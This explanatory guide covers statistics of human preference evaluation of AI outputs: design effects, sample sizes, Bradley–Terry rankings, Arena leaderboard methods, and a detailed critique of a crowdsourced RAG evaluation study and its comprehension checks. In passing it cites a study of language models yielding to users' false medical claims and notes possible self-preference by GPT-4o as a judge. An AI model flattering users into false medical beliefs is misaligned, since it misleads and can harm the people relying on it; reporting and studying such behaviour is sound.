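The correction, which is the same as for correlated voters on a panel, divides the number of votes by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per item and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same item. When every item has the same number of votes, ρ is almost the same as Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.37 in the invented study. With three votes per item, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.37 = 1.74, so the 300 votes are equivalent to about 172 independent ones. The standard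 error rises to 3.8 points and the interval widens to 48–62%.

A resampling procedure called the bootstrap gives the same answer without a formula. The researcher draws 100 articles at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so article 17 might appear twice and article 18 not at all. Each time an article is drawn, all three of its votes are included. The researcher calculates the win rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap works equally well for vote shares, majority win rates and more complicated rankings. Drawing the 300 votes individually would make the interval too narrow again.

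Items can also depend on each other. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of language models that yield to users' false medical claims, people labelled 480 items built from ten medical questions. The study allowed for a design effect with 48 items per question. If the correlation within a question were 0.1, the 480 items would be equivalent to 84 independent ones. A researcher who writes ten prompts about each of ten news stories should therefore resample stories rather than individual prompts.

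Responses from the same worker are also dependent. Suppose 15 workers each judge 20 of the articles. A worker who strongly prefers short summaries then affects 20 responses, and resampling articles treats that preference as fixed. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using ratings of safety and toxicity instead of pairwise choices. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers simulated a good model and a slightly worse one, and tested whether 5,000 ratings were enough to tell them apart by accuracy. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept each rater's answers together. In a second dataset, where the same people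 had rated whole batches of 20 comments, keeping the batches together raised the smallest sufficient number of ratings from 500 to 2,500.

When there are enough workers, a researcher can resample them as well as the articles. If the same three people judged every article, adding a thousand articles would make the estimate of their preferences more precise, but those preferences might still differ from other workers'.

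### How many items a study needs

When the true win rate is near 50%, a study with 100 independent items has a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes 400 items, and halving it again takes 1,600.

To plan a study, the researcher first chooses how small a lead is worth detecting. The usual targets are a 5% significance level, meaning that the study reports a difference in only 5% of cases when there is none, and 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of the chosen size in 80% of cases. The approximate number of items is

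n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / d)²

where d is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a true win rate of 55%, d is 0.05 and n is 28² = 784.

| True win rate | Items needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 58% | 310 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 65% | 90 |

These numbers include only comparisons with a winner. A researcher who needs 780 such comparisons and expects to discard 40% of the total as ties must collect 1,300.

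With 100 articles, the hypothetical study had only about a one in six chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% for B. B would have needed about 60 wins for the result to be statistically significant, so the study could detect B's true lead of 10 points only by overestimating it as about 20 points or more.

### More articles or more workers

For a fixed number of votes, spreading them over more articles always gives a more precise vote share, as long as votes on the same article are positively correlated and the articles themselves cost nothing. With the correlation of 0.37 from the invented study, 300 votes could be spent in these ways:

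| Workers per article | Articles | Standard error of the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |
| 3 | 100 | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 60 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 30 | 6.0 points |

Majority voting widens a model's lead, so fewer articles are needed to detect it. If every worker has the same 55% preference for B, three-person majorities raise it to 57.5%, and about 350 articles are enough to detect the larger lead. However, this takes 1,050 votes in total, compared with 780 when one worker judges each article.

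Articles do cost something, though. Someone has to choose each one and write a comprehension check for it. If an article costs c to prepare and a response costs r, the best number of workers per article is about

√((c / r) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

At $0.60 per response and $3 per article, the best number of workers is √(5 × 0.63/0.37) = 2.9, or about three. If writing the checks cost almost nothing, one worker would be better.

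Evidence from machine translation supports using more items rather than more raters per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems. They repeatedly sampled small studies from these ratings and measured how often a second study confirmed the direction of every significant difference in the first. They recommend one rater per document, because studies with one rater on n documents were more repeatable than studies with two raters on half as many. They also recommend giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater, which a pairwise comparison does automatically. They warn that the best balance between documents and raters may differ in tasks where raters disagree more, which could well include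 judging preferences with crowd workers.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different question. They asked which of two models better predicts how a population responds to each item, such as how toxic people find a comment. One response per comment can't show that people are split on it. In their simulations, even five to ten responses per item were often too few, and with a fixed budget it was sometimes better to collect as many as 100. Pandita and colleagues found that the best number also depends on the measure, with 40 to 100 raters per item often working best for measures of the whole spread of opinion and a single rater being enough for accuracy on the toxicity data.

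To estimate a win rate over many articles, it is usually better to spend money on more articles before adding workers per article. Extra workers are worth paying for when articles are scarce, when other people will use the individual labels, or when the study is about disagreement between workers.

### Strengths for three or more models

A single win rate describes two models. With more, the researcher has a win rate for every pair and usually wants one list. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength s and assumes that

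P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A model with strength 2 should beat a model with strength 1 in two thirds of comparisons. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the researcher can set one model's strength to 1 and measure the others against it.

Suppose the researcher adds a third summariser, C, and gets majority labels for each pair on the same 100 articles. B beats A 58 to 42, A beats C 60 to 40, and B beats C 62 to 38. In total B has 120 wins, A has 102 and C has 78. The fitting procedure starts by giving every model a strength of 1 and then updates each strength by this rule:

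new strength = total wins / sum over opponents of (comparisons / (own strength + opponent's strength))

In the first round, B gets 120 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.20, A gets 1.02 and C gets 0.78. In the second round, B gets 120 / (100/2.22 + 100/1.98) = 1.26, A gets 1.01 and C gets 0.74. After a few more rounds, the ratios between the strengths stop changing. With C's strength set to 1, A's is 1.386 and B's is 1.771.

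| Pair | Observed wins | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 58 of 100 | 56.1% |
| A against C | 60 of 100 | 58.1% |
| B against C | 62 of 100 | 63.9% |

The fitted rates reproduce each model's total number of wins (for B, 56.1 + 63.9 = 120), but they don't match the observed result for every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that B beats C equal the odds that B beats A times the odds that A beats C. If the first two observed results were exactly right, B should beat C 67% of the time, but it won only 62%. The fit spreads this discrepancy over all three pairs. With a standard error of about 5 points per pair, the discrepancy could easily be chance. To get intervals for the strengths, the researcher resamples articles as before, keeping each article's labels for all three pairs together.

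Leaderboards often convert strengths to a scale like the one used to rate chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. On that scale B leads A by 43 points and C by 99. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that Arena, the public voting site that began as Chatbot Arena, uses this scale but not the Elo rating method, which gives recent games more weight. Small leads mean little in practice. In the July 2025 data that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* uses as an example, the top model led the second by 26 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of their direct comparisons.

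The basic model has no place for ties. Arena's solution, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, describe it, is to count each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for answers about scientific literature, does the same by duplicating every vote and splitting the ties equally. A model by Davidson from 1970 instead treats a tie as a third outcome, with chances in the proportions

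i wins : tie : j wins = √(s_i/s_j) : ν : √(s_j/s_i)

where ν is larger when ties are more common. With strengths of 4 and 1 and ν = 1, the proportions are 2 : 1 : 0.5, so the stronger model wins 57% of comparisons, ties 29% and loses 14%.

Bradley–Terry can rank models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. This is useful when there are hundreds of models, but the ranking then depends on the assumption that odds multiply along that chain. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 comparisons with a winner, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. A likely reason is that closely related models share most of their quirks, so voters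 compare them on the few things that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, and such a company should compare the two directly.

Uneven data can also make a ranking less accurate. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) reports a test of several rating methods on held-out votes. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a method popular in competitive video gaming, handled uneven numbers better.

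### When the majority goes in a circle

A list of strengths assumes that the models have an order. Three workers can each have a perfectly consistent order and still produce none as a group:

| Worker | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Workers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, workers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and workers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority votes therefore form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Nobody has made a mistake or contradicted themselves. Condorcet, who formulated the jury theorem, also described this paradox.

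Suppose the same pattern holds on all 100 articles. A then wins every majority label against B, B wins every one against C, and C wins every one against A. Each model has 100 wins out of 200, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Three identical models judged by coin flips would get the same strengths. Someone who sees only the strengths can't tell that each worker has a clear favourite, or that the best model depends on the reader.

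The ranking can also depend on how often the researcher compares each pair. If the researcher fits the strengths to the individual votes and compares A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A comes first, C second and B last. Comparing B with C twice as often as the other pairs puts B first. A researcher can guard against this by reporting the win rate for every pair next to the strengths, which means three win rates for three models and 45 for ten.

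Cycles may be rare in practice. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new Arena votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry. But Arena pools votes from a very large number of voters and prompts, which could hide cycles within particular groups. A small panel with a few strong preferences is more likely to produce them.

### Letting judges differ

Instead of averaging the judges' differences away, a researcher can estimate them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, extend Bradley–Terry so that each judge, human or AI, has two personal characteristics. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds that judge k prefers output i to output j is

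γ_k × (μ_i − μ_j) + u_k × (v_i − v_j)

The μ values are the consensus scores, which all judges share. Judge k's sensitivity, γ_k, controls how strongly they react to differences in consensus score. If two outputs are one point apart, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The second term covers real differences in taste. Each output has a position v on some quality that divides the judges, such as technical correctness versus polish, and u_k is how far judge k leans one way or the other. The full method allows several such qualities and finds them from the votes, so the researcher doesn't have to name them in advance.

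Their example has three answers to a programming question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A programming expert prefers A to B with probability 0.62, while two general judges each do so with probability 0.15. Their pooled votes favor A over B only 31% of the time, so ordinary Bradley–Terry ranks B first, and collecting more votes only makes that ranking more certain. Adjusting for sensitivity alone doesn't help, since all three judges are equally sensitive. The extended model still ranks B first in the consensus, but its estimates also show that the expert prefers A. The researcher then has to decide whose opinion matters, but at least knows there is a choice. A study with more experts on its panel could reach a different order.

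The extended model correctly predicted 65% of held-back choices on data from Chatbot Arena, against 58% for ordinary Bradley–Terry. On another dataset, accuracy rose only from 61% to 62%. The method offers limited protection when a large part of the panel shares a bias. The team added a source that always favoured certain models and contributed about as many comparisons as all the other judges together. On the Chatbot Arena data, the correlation between the rankings with and without this source fell to 0.17. On one of the other three datasets, every method they tried reversed the ranking.

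The standard version of the method also needs each judge's comparisons to connect all the models, so it suits a few AI judges or experts who each make hundreds of comparisons. A crowd worker who judges only three articles provides almost no information about their personal taste.

### Public voting sites

On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before that moment count. By June 2026 visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, as Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported. Each visitor normally judges only their own prompt, so an item has one vote and there is no majority to take. (Arena's video leaderboards used to be an exception, because other people could vote on the same pair, but now only the person who wrote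 the prompt can.)

Arena uses votes efficiently by collecting one per item, and its prompts come from people who presumably want the answers. But a researcher with a paid panel can choose the prompts, ask about informativeness separately from conciseness, test whether workers read the text and measure how much they agree on each item. Arena can do little of this with one vote from a visitor it knows little about. Its votes are also not fully independent, because one person can vote any number of times. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports as many as 118 votes from one session, although about 70% of votes were the first in their session.

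Arena relies on filters and weights instead of comprehension checks. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena keeps only a limited number of votes on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It removes conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, which account for less than 4%. Since September 2025 it has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Among the remaining comparisons, it gives less weight to more common kinds of match-up so that they don't dominate the fit.

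Arena also adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for known biases. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the original site, introduced a correction for answer length and formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these chats tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It now corrects for both biases.

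A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. Arena shows each model's rank next to the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If two models' rank ranges overlap, Arena treats them as tied, whatever their order in the list.

Published critiques give good reasons to take the ranges more seriously than the order. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes with the most influence on first place. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of these versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, changing the winner required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost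 never matter. The Arena result shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that the whole ranking is arbitrary.

Selective reporting is a different problem that can inflate a model's score. *Leaderboard Hacking* cites earlier work arguing that private testing and uneven sampling on Arena favoured some companies. If a company privately tests ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 8 points, the best-scoring one will come out about 12 points too high on average. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants before release, but it marks the chosen model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. Only new votes can correct the inflated score, and they must eventually outweigh or replace the old ones.

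People can also manipulate rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that an attacker could promote a favoured model on a site without bot protection and similar defences. *Leaderboard Hacking* argues that a leaderboard that relies on Bradley–Terry can be manipulated even if it is run impartially.

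## A documented study from recruitment to ranking

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, by Lukas Gienapp, Tim Hagen and colleagues (2025), is one of the few papers that describe a crowd evaluation in enough detail for a reader to check each decision. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a query and a language model writes an answer from them. The team wanted to know whether crowd workers could judge such answers reliably and cheaply.

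### Six answers on every topic

The topics came from the 2024 RAG track of TREC, an annual test of search systems. For each topic, a search system retrieved 20 passages. Three freelance writers each used them to write an answer of about 250 words, one as a bulleted list, one as an essay and one as a news article. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote three more answers from the same passages and instructions.

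The team hired 34 writers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $2.50 per answer, which took about ten minutes on average. The writers were not experts, and their median rating of their own knowledge of a topic was 2 out of 5. To catch anyone using a language model, the team replayed recordings of the writers' typing and looked for signs such as pasted text or a lack of typing errors. They replaced 86 answers that failed their checks.

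For the judging stage, the team chose 65 of the 301 topics. Each topic had six answers, which make 15 possible pairs, or 975 across the 65 topics. The team showed 377 of these pairs a second time with left and right reversed, bringing the total to 1,352. Five workers compared each pair on seven dimensions, which makes 47,320 judgements.

The team turned each dimension into a short question. For logical coherence, workers chose the response that "is easier to follow", and for broad coverage the one that "looks at more aspects of the topic". For internal consistency, they chose the one that "is clearer about how different views fit together". This last wording does not quite match its label, since an answer that presents only one view may be consistent but has no views to fit together. Workers could choose a tie on every dimension except overall quality.

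### Recruitment and the ten-minute limit

The judges were 420 workers on Prolific. The team admitted only people whose main language was English, who lived in a country where English is an official language, and who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 99%.

Each questionnaire contained 15 pairs and paid $5.50. Workers took 25 minutes on average, a rate of $13.20 an hour. The judging cost $3,672.54 in total, or just under 8 cents per judgement, including pilot studies, platform fees and tax. Most workers completed one questionnaire.

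The team rejected any questionnaire that a worker finished in under ten minutes and had other workers judge the same pairs. Ten minutes allows 20 seconds for each of the 30 answers, if the 105 questions take no time. By the team's estimate, a fast reader gets through 120 words in 20 seconds, about half an answer. The limit could catch people who clicked through without reading, but not people who skimmed. Even the average worker, who took 25 minutes, must have read quickly, because reading 30 answers of 250 words in that time requires 300 words a minute and leaves no time for the questions.

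Gienapp and colleagues do not report how many questionnaires they rejected, and they describe no comprehension check or gold questions. To handle workers who misunderstood the task or did it badly, they relied on having five workers per pair, reasoning that most of the five would be unlikely to fail on the same one. They also weighted the votes by MACE's estimates of the workers' competence.

### Agreement before and after filtering

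The five workers who judged each pair agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a mean Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. This version of alpha treats the answers as ordered, so a vote for A and a vote for a tie count as a smaller disagreement than a vote for A and a vote for B. The team blamed the low agreement on a small group of poor workers and a small group of pairs too similar to tell apart.

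They removed the votes of the workers with the lowest MACE scores, about a quarter of the total, while keeping at least three votes on every pair. Mean alpha rose to 0.41. They then set aside the pairs whose texts were hard to tell apart, and alpha rose to 0.48.

| Dimension | Better answer, according to the question | All votes | Without low-scoring workers | Also without hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
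| Topical correctness | Answers the query better | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Logical coherence | Is easier to follow | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Stylistic coherence | Has a more consistent style | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Broad coverage | Covers more aspects | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Deep coverage | Gives more detail | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Internal consistency | Relates different views more clearly | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
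| Overall quality | Is better overall | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Mean | | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Alpha would have risen somewhat even if every worker had been equally careful, because removing the people who disagree most raises agreement. For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose groups of five equally good workers each judge 15 pairs with two options, and alpha is 0.19. In every group, someone will agree with the others least by chance. Removing that person from each group raises alpha to about 0.28. That increase is about two fifths of the rise from 0.19 to 0.41. The effect would be smaller if each worker's score drew on all seven questions, because chance matters less over more votes, and larger if the researcher removed a quarter of the workers instead of a fifth.

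The rest of the rise must come from lasting differences between workers, possibly in taste as well as in care. Webis, the research group behind the study, published a dataset with the paper. It shows that the same five people judged all 15 pairs in a questionnaire, so most workers' scores depend on a comparison with just four others.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated crowds of almost the same shape, with five votes per item and about 17 items per worker. In many of the simulations, a fifth of the workers honestly disagreed with the rest on some items. On average, MACE's scores correlated at only 0.58 with workers' true competence, so removing the lowest-scoring quarter would exclude a fair number of good workers.

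A quarter is also a lot to remove. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested MACE on two sets of subjective ratings that included known spammers. MACE helped in only one set, where it was most accurate when they removed just the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people, even though 15% were spammers. Neither set contained pairwise comparisons, so the right cut-off for Gienapp and colleagues' study may be different.

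Some of the improvement is probably real. The time limit was lenient and nothing else tested whether people had read the answers, so careless workers could easily get through. A fairer test would score workers on half of their pairs and measure alpha on the other half. Workers who had been unlucky on the first half would do no worse than anyone else on the second, so removing them would not raise alpha. The published data make this test possible because they include all five votes on every pair and an identifier for each worker.

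Even this test could not separate a careless worker from one with unusual tastes, because both would keep disagreeing with the others. Workers' clicking behaviour is a better guide, because the data include which answer was on the left, making it easy to find people who almost always clicked the same side. MACE can also detect this habit because the votes are stored as left or right.

For a researcher planning a similar study, 0.19 is the more useful figure because it covers all the votes that this recruitment and time limit produced. The figure of 0.41 excludes the votes of a quarter of the workers, which had also been paid for.

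### Pairs that nobody could separate

The team called a pair hard if it had no majority on at least four of the seven dimensions. With five votes and three options, a dimension has no majority only when the votes split two, two and one. Overall quality was a forced choice between the two texts, so it always had a majority, and a hard pair had to lack one on at least four of the other six dimensions. By this definition, 290 pairs (21%) were hard.

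Setting these pairs aside also raises alpha automatically, because the team chose them for having the most divided votes. With all workers included, mean alpha was 0.27 on the remaining pairs and −0.07 on the hard ones. A negative alpha means that workers disagreed more than chance would predict, which is expected for pairs selected this way.

Workers could have disagreed because the answers were alike or because the workers were careless. To help tell which, the team had three of its own members judge 30 of the hard pairs. These experts agreed with each other little more than the crowd workers did, with a mean alpha of 0.03, though they chose ties more often. The crowd workers' reluctance to choose ties probably made them appear to disagree about some pairs that were nearly equal.

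The expert check suggests that these pairs were hard, but the evidence would be stronger if the experts had also judged some of the other 1,062 pairs. If they had agreed well on those, the problem would clearly be the hard pairs, and if not, it might be the questions.

Gienapp and colleagues also used this check to look for systematic failure, where most workers on a panel make the same mistake, and found no evidence of it. But the check was poorly suited to detecting it, because they chose the 30 pairs on which the crowd had mostly failed to reach a majority, and a shared mistake would produce a majority. For example, if most workers had preferred the more confident answer regardless of its content, their votes would have agreed, and the experts would not have been given those pairs. Testing for systematic failure would require experts to judge pairs on which the crowd was nearly unanimous.

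Leaving hard pairs out of a comparison of two models would exaggerate the gap between them, as leaving out ties does.

### Order effects and single scores

To test whether the left-hand answer had an advantage, the team used the 377 pairs that workers had judged in both orders. If position influenced the votes, workers who saw the same order should agree more than workers who saw different orders. Mean alpha was 0.18 in one order, 0.20 in the other and 0.18 when the team pooled the two. The gap was no larger than 0.04 on any dimension, so they concluded that order made almost no difference.

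This test could easily miss a bias toward the left answer. Suppose workers chose the left answer 60% of the time when both were equally good. Alpha corrects for how common each vote is, so it hides most of this bias. If alpha would otherwise be 0.19, it would be about 0.20 within each order and just under 0.19 after pooling, a difference of about 0.01 that would be very hard to notice. Counting left and right votes directly would be a much better test, and the published data allow it.

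The team's test for fatigue is more convincing. Mean alpha was 0.19 for the first seven pairs in a questionnaire and 0.20 for the rest. If tired workers had started clicking at random, alpha should have fallen in the second half.

The team also tried scoring answers one at a time. Five workers rated each of 47 answers on the same seven dimensions, using four-point scales such as "very basic" to "very detailed". After the same correction with MACE, mean alpha was 0.21, about half the corrected alpha for pairwise comparisons.

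This advantage for comparing is much larger than the 0.02 or less that Song and colleagues found among professional translators. Crowd workers may benefit more from having a second text because they have less idea of what a good answer looks like. However, the single scores came from a small sample, and a four-point scale gives people more ways to disagree.

Comparing every pair of texts takes more judgments than scoring each text separately when there are several. Six answers need six ratings or 15 comparisons, and twenty answers need 20 or 190. A study of two models avoids this problem because it has only one pair per prompt.

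### Did workers tell the dimensions apart?

Rating text on seven dimensions is useful only if workers can tell them apart, so the team measured how closely the final labels on each pair of dimensions matched. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two sets of labels rank everything in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.37, which the team took as a sign that workers could distinguish the dimensions.

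Low correlations can also come from noise. If individual votes correlate at 0.19, as alpha suggests, the averages of two panels of five would correlate at only about 0.54, even if both panels answered the same question. The mean correlation of 0.37 between different questions is not far below that.

The pattern of correlations is better evidence than the mean. Broad and deep coverage had the highest correlation, 0.57, against a ceiling of about 0.66 for these two dimensions. Workers may have treated "more aspects" and "more detail" as nearly the same question. Logical coherence and broad coverage had the lowest correlation, 0.18, which is far lower than noise could explain. Workers clearly distinguished how easy an answer was to follow from how much it covered.

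Overall quality correlated most with topical correctness (0.52) and least with stylistic coherence (0.36). Workers may have cared most about whether an answer addressed the query, but each worker answered all seven questions about a pair, so a general liking for one answer could also have influenced their other judgements. The correlations do not show which judgement came first.

### How the answers ranked

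Gienapp and colleagues turned the labels into a ranking by fitting a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, separately for each topic and dimension. They graded the six answers from 6 (best) to 1 (worst), then averaged the grades over topics.

| Style | Overall, human | Overall, GPT-4o | Easier to follow, human | Easier to follow, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 3.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
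| Essay | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| News article | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| All styles | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

GPT-4o's answers ranked higher than the human answers on every dimension, and significantly so on all except broad and deep coverage. If the two sources had been equally good, both would have averaged 3.5. GPT-4o's average of 4.2 for overall quality means that its answers ranked above human answers on the same topic about 73% of the time.

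The format mattered almost as much as the writer. Lists beat essays and news articles on overall quality, coverage and ease of following. Even the human lists ranked well above GPT-4o's essays on ease of following, 4.2 against 3.1. A study comparing a model that usually writes lists with one that usually writes paragraphs could therefore measure a difference in layout, which a single line in the prompt might remove.

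The grades show the order of the answers but not the distance between them. Six nearly identical answers would still receive grades from 1 to 6. This is a concern because workers could not rank the two answers in a fifth of the pairs. The paper also does not report the ranking under plain majority votes. With a lead of this size, the top model would probably still come first, but the order of two closely matched models might change.

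GPT-4o beat freelancers who knew little about the topic, had about ten minutes to write and were paid $2.50 per answer. An expert with an afternoon to spare could have done much better, so the result doesn't show that AI writes better answers than people in general.

### GPT-4o as a judge

The team then gave GPT-4o the workers' instructions and asked it to judge the pairs that people had seen in both orders. It answered all seven questions at once in one test and each question separately in another. The 10,556 judgements cost $44.70, or less than half a cent each, compared with nearly 8 cents for a human judgement.

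GPT-4o's choices agreed little with the crowd's. Its alpha with the final human labels averaged about 0.10 in both tests and was practically zero for deep coverage. By a rough estimate, another worker from the same crowd would reach about 0.3 with a panel of five, so noise in the human labels doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's low alpha.

GPT-4o was much more consistent than the workers. When the team reversed the order of the two answers, GPT-4o's alpha with its own earlier choices averaged 0.65 when it answered all the questions together and 0.76 when it answered them separately. A researcher who looked only at these figures might overrate it as a judge.

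GPT-4o also gave similar judgments on different questions. In its labels, each dimension's average correlation with the others was between 0.64 and 0.86, compared with 0.28 to 0.43 in the human labels. GPT-4o seems to have applied one general preference per pair to every question. Some of the gap may be due to noise in the human labels, which lowers their correlations. GPT-4o also wrote half of the answers it compared, so a bias toward its own style could have affected its choices.

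Simpler automatic measures also did poorly. The team took the crowd's favourite answer on each topic as a model answer and ranked the other five by how closely their wording or meaning resembled it. The correlation with the crowd's ranking was at most 0.34 across three such measures and all seven dimensions.

GPT-4o is an old model, so its results are weak evidence about current AI judges. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on pairs of answers about health checkups. Two human evaluators chose the same answer for 110 of 120 queries, and the AI judges agreed with the evaluators less often than the evaluators agreed with each other. Part of this gap may exist because the AI judges mostly scored each answer separately, while the evaluators compared two.

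### What the workers were not asked

Gienapp and colleagues took six of their seven dimensions from an earlier list of ten and added overall quality as a baseline. They left out two items on clarity because clarity depends on what the person asking wants to know, which the TREC topics do not specify. They also left out factual correctness and external consistency (whether an answer agrees with its sources) because judging either would have meant checking each answer closely against the documents, which is hardly possible in 100 seconds per pair.

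These omissions make sense for a low-cost crowd study, but they limit the conclusions the ranking can support. People use retrieval largely to base answers on real documents, and none of the seven questions tested whether the answers did this. For "topical correctness", workers judged only which response "better answers the query", so an answer with an invented statistic could easily win, and the statistic might even help it win on detail.

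## Tests of comprehension checks and screening

Gienapp and colleagues relied on a ten-minute limit to catch careless workers, and none of their questions tested whether workers had read the answers. Researchers who do ask such questions tend to call them all "attention checks", whatever they measure, but a worker can easily pass one kind and fail another.

### What each check measures

| Check | Example | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
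|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed question | "Choose 'Right' for this question" | The worker was reading the questions | Whether they read the article |
| Comprehension check | A question about a fact in the article | The worker read and understood that part of the article | Whether they can compare two summaries |
| Gold question | A pair in which one summary is plainly better | The worker can judge an obvious case | How they judge close cases |
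| Qualification test | Twenty practice pairs before admission | The worker has the skill | Whether they keep trying once admitted |
| Minimum time | No submissions in under two minutes | The page was open for long enough | What the worker did in that time |

*HireWatch* (2026), a study of whether language models comply with US employment law, used several checks. Prolific respondents had to select 25 items from a list of 200, most of them interview questions. Two items on the list were instructions to select that item. A separate question tested whether respondents understood the task by asking how many items they had to select. One group of 150 also received a company memo and had to say which areas it told them to evaluate, and 120 of them (80%) answered correctly. Someone who skimmed the list but read the memo closely could miss the two instructions and still answer the memo question correctly.

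Minimum times are the weakest check, because a worker can leave a browser tab open while doing something else. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried a time filter on 276 Mechanical Turk workers who had rated summaries with almost no agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08). They kept only workers who had spent longer than the estimated reading time and had finished at least three tasks. The 25 who remained agreed hardly more than the full group.

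### Good and bad questions about the swimming pool

In the invented study, article 17 reports that the town of Norvale will close its public pool. "How many residents signed the petition?" would be a bad comprehension check because summary B gives the number, so a worker could answer without opening the article. Workers looking for the answer would also read summary B more closely than summary A. "Why is the pool closing?" would be just as bad because both summaries give the reason.

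The study's actual question was "According to the article, what did inspectors find in March?" A good set of options would be:

- Cracked filter pipes
- Loose tiles
- A petition against the closure
- Unsafe levels of chlorine

The answer appears only in the article, and workers can't work it out from general knowledge because tiles and chlorine are just as plausible at a swimming pool. The petition option is meant to attract workers who have read only the summaries, and the third worker on article 17 chose it. The question should come after the two comparisons so that it doesn't suggest that the pipes are the most important part of the story.

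The researcher can test the question cheaply before the study starts. A few people get both summaries without the article. If many more than a quarter of them answer correctly, people can answer the question without reading the article. A few others get the article as well, and nearly all of them should be right. If they aren't, the question is probably ambiguous or too hard.

Even a good comprehension question covers only one fact. A worker can search the article for a word from the question, such as "March", and find the answer in seconds, so a correct answer is weak evidence that they read the rest. Asking two questions, one about the beginning of the article and one about the end, would make this shortcut less attractive.

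### How many mistakes to allow

If a comprehension check has three questions with four options each and requires all three answers to be right, a worker who guesses every answer passes 1.6% of the time (0.25³). A careful worker who gets each question right 90% of the time fails the check 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

If workers need only two of the three answers right to pass, the guesser passes with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%. The careful worker passes with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% and fails only 2.8% of the time.

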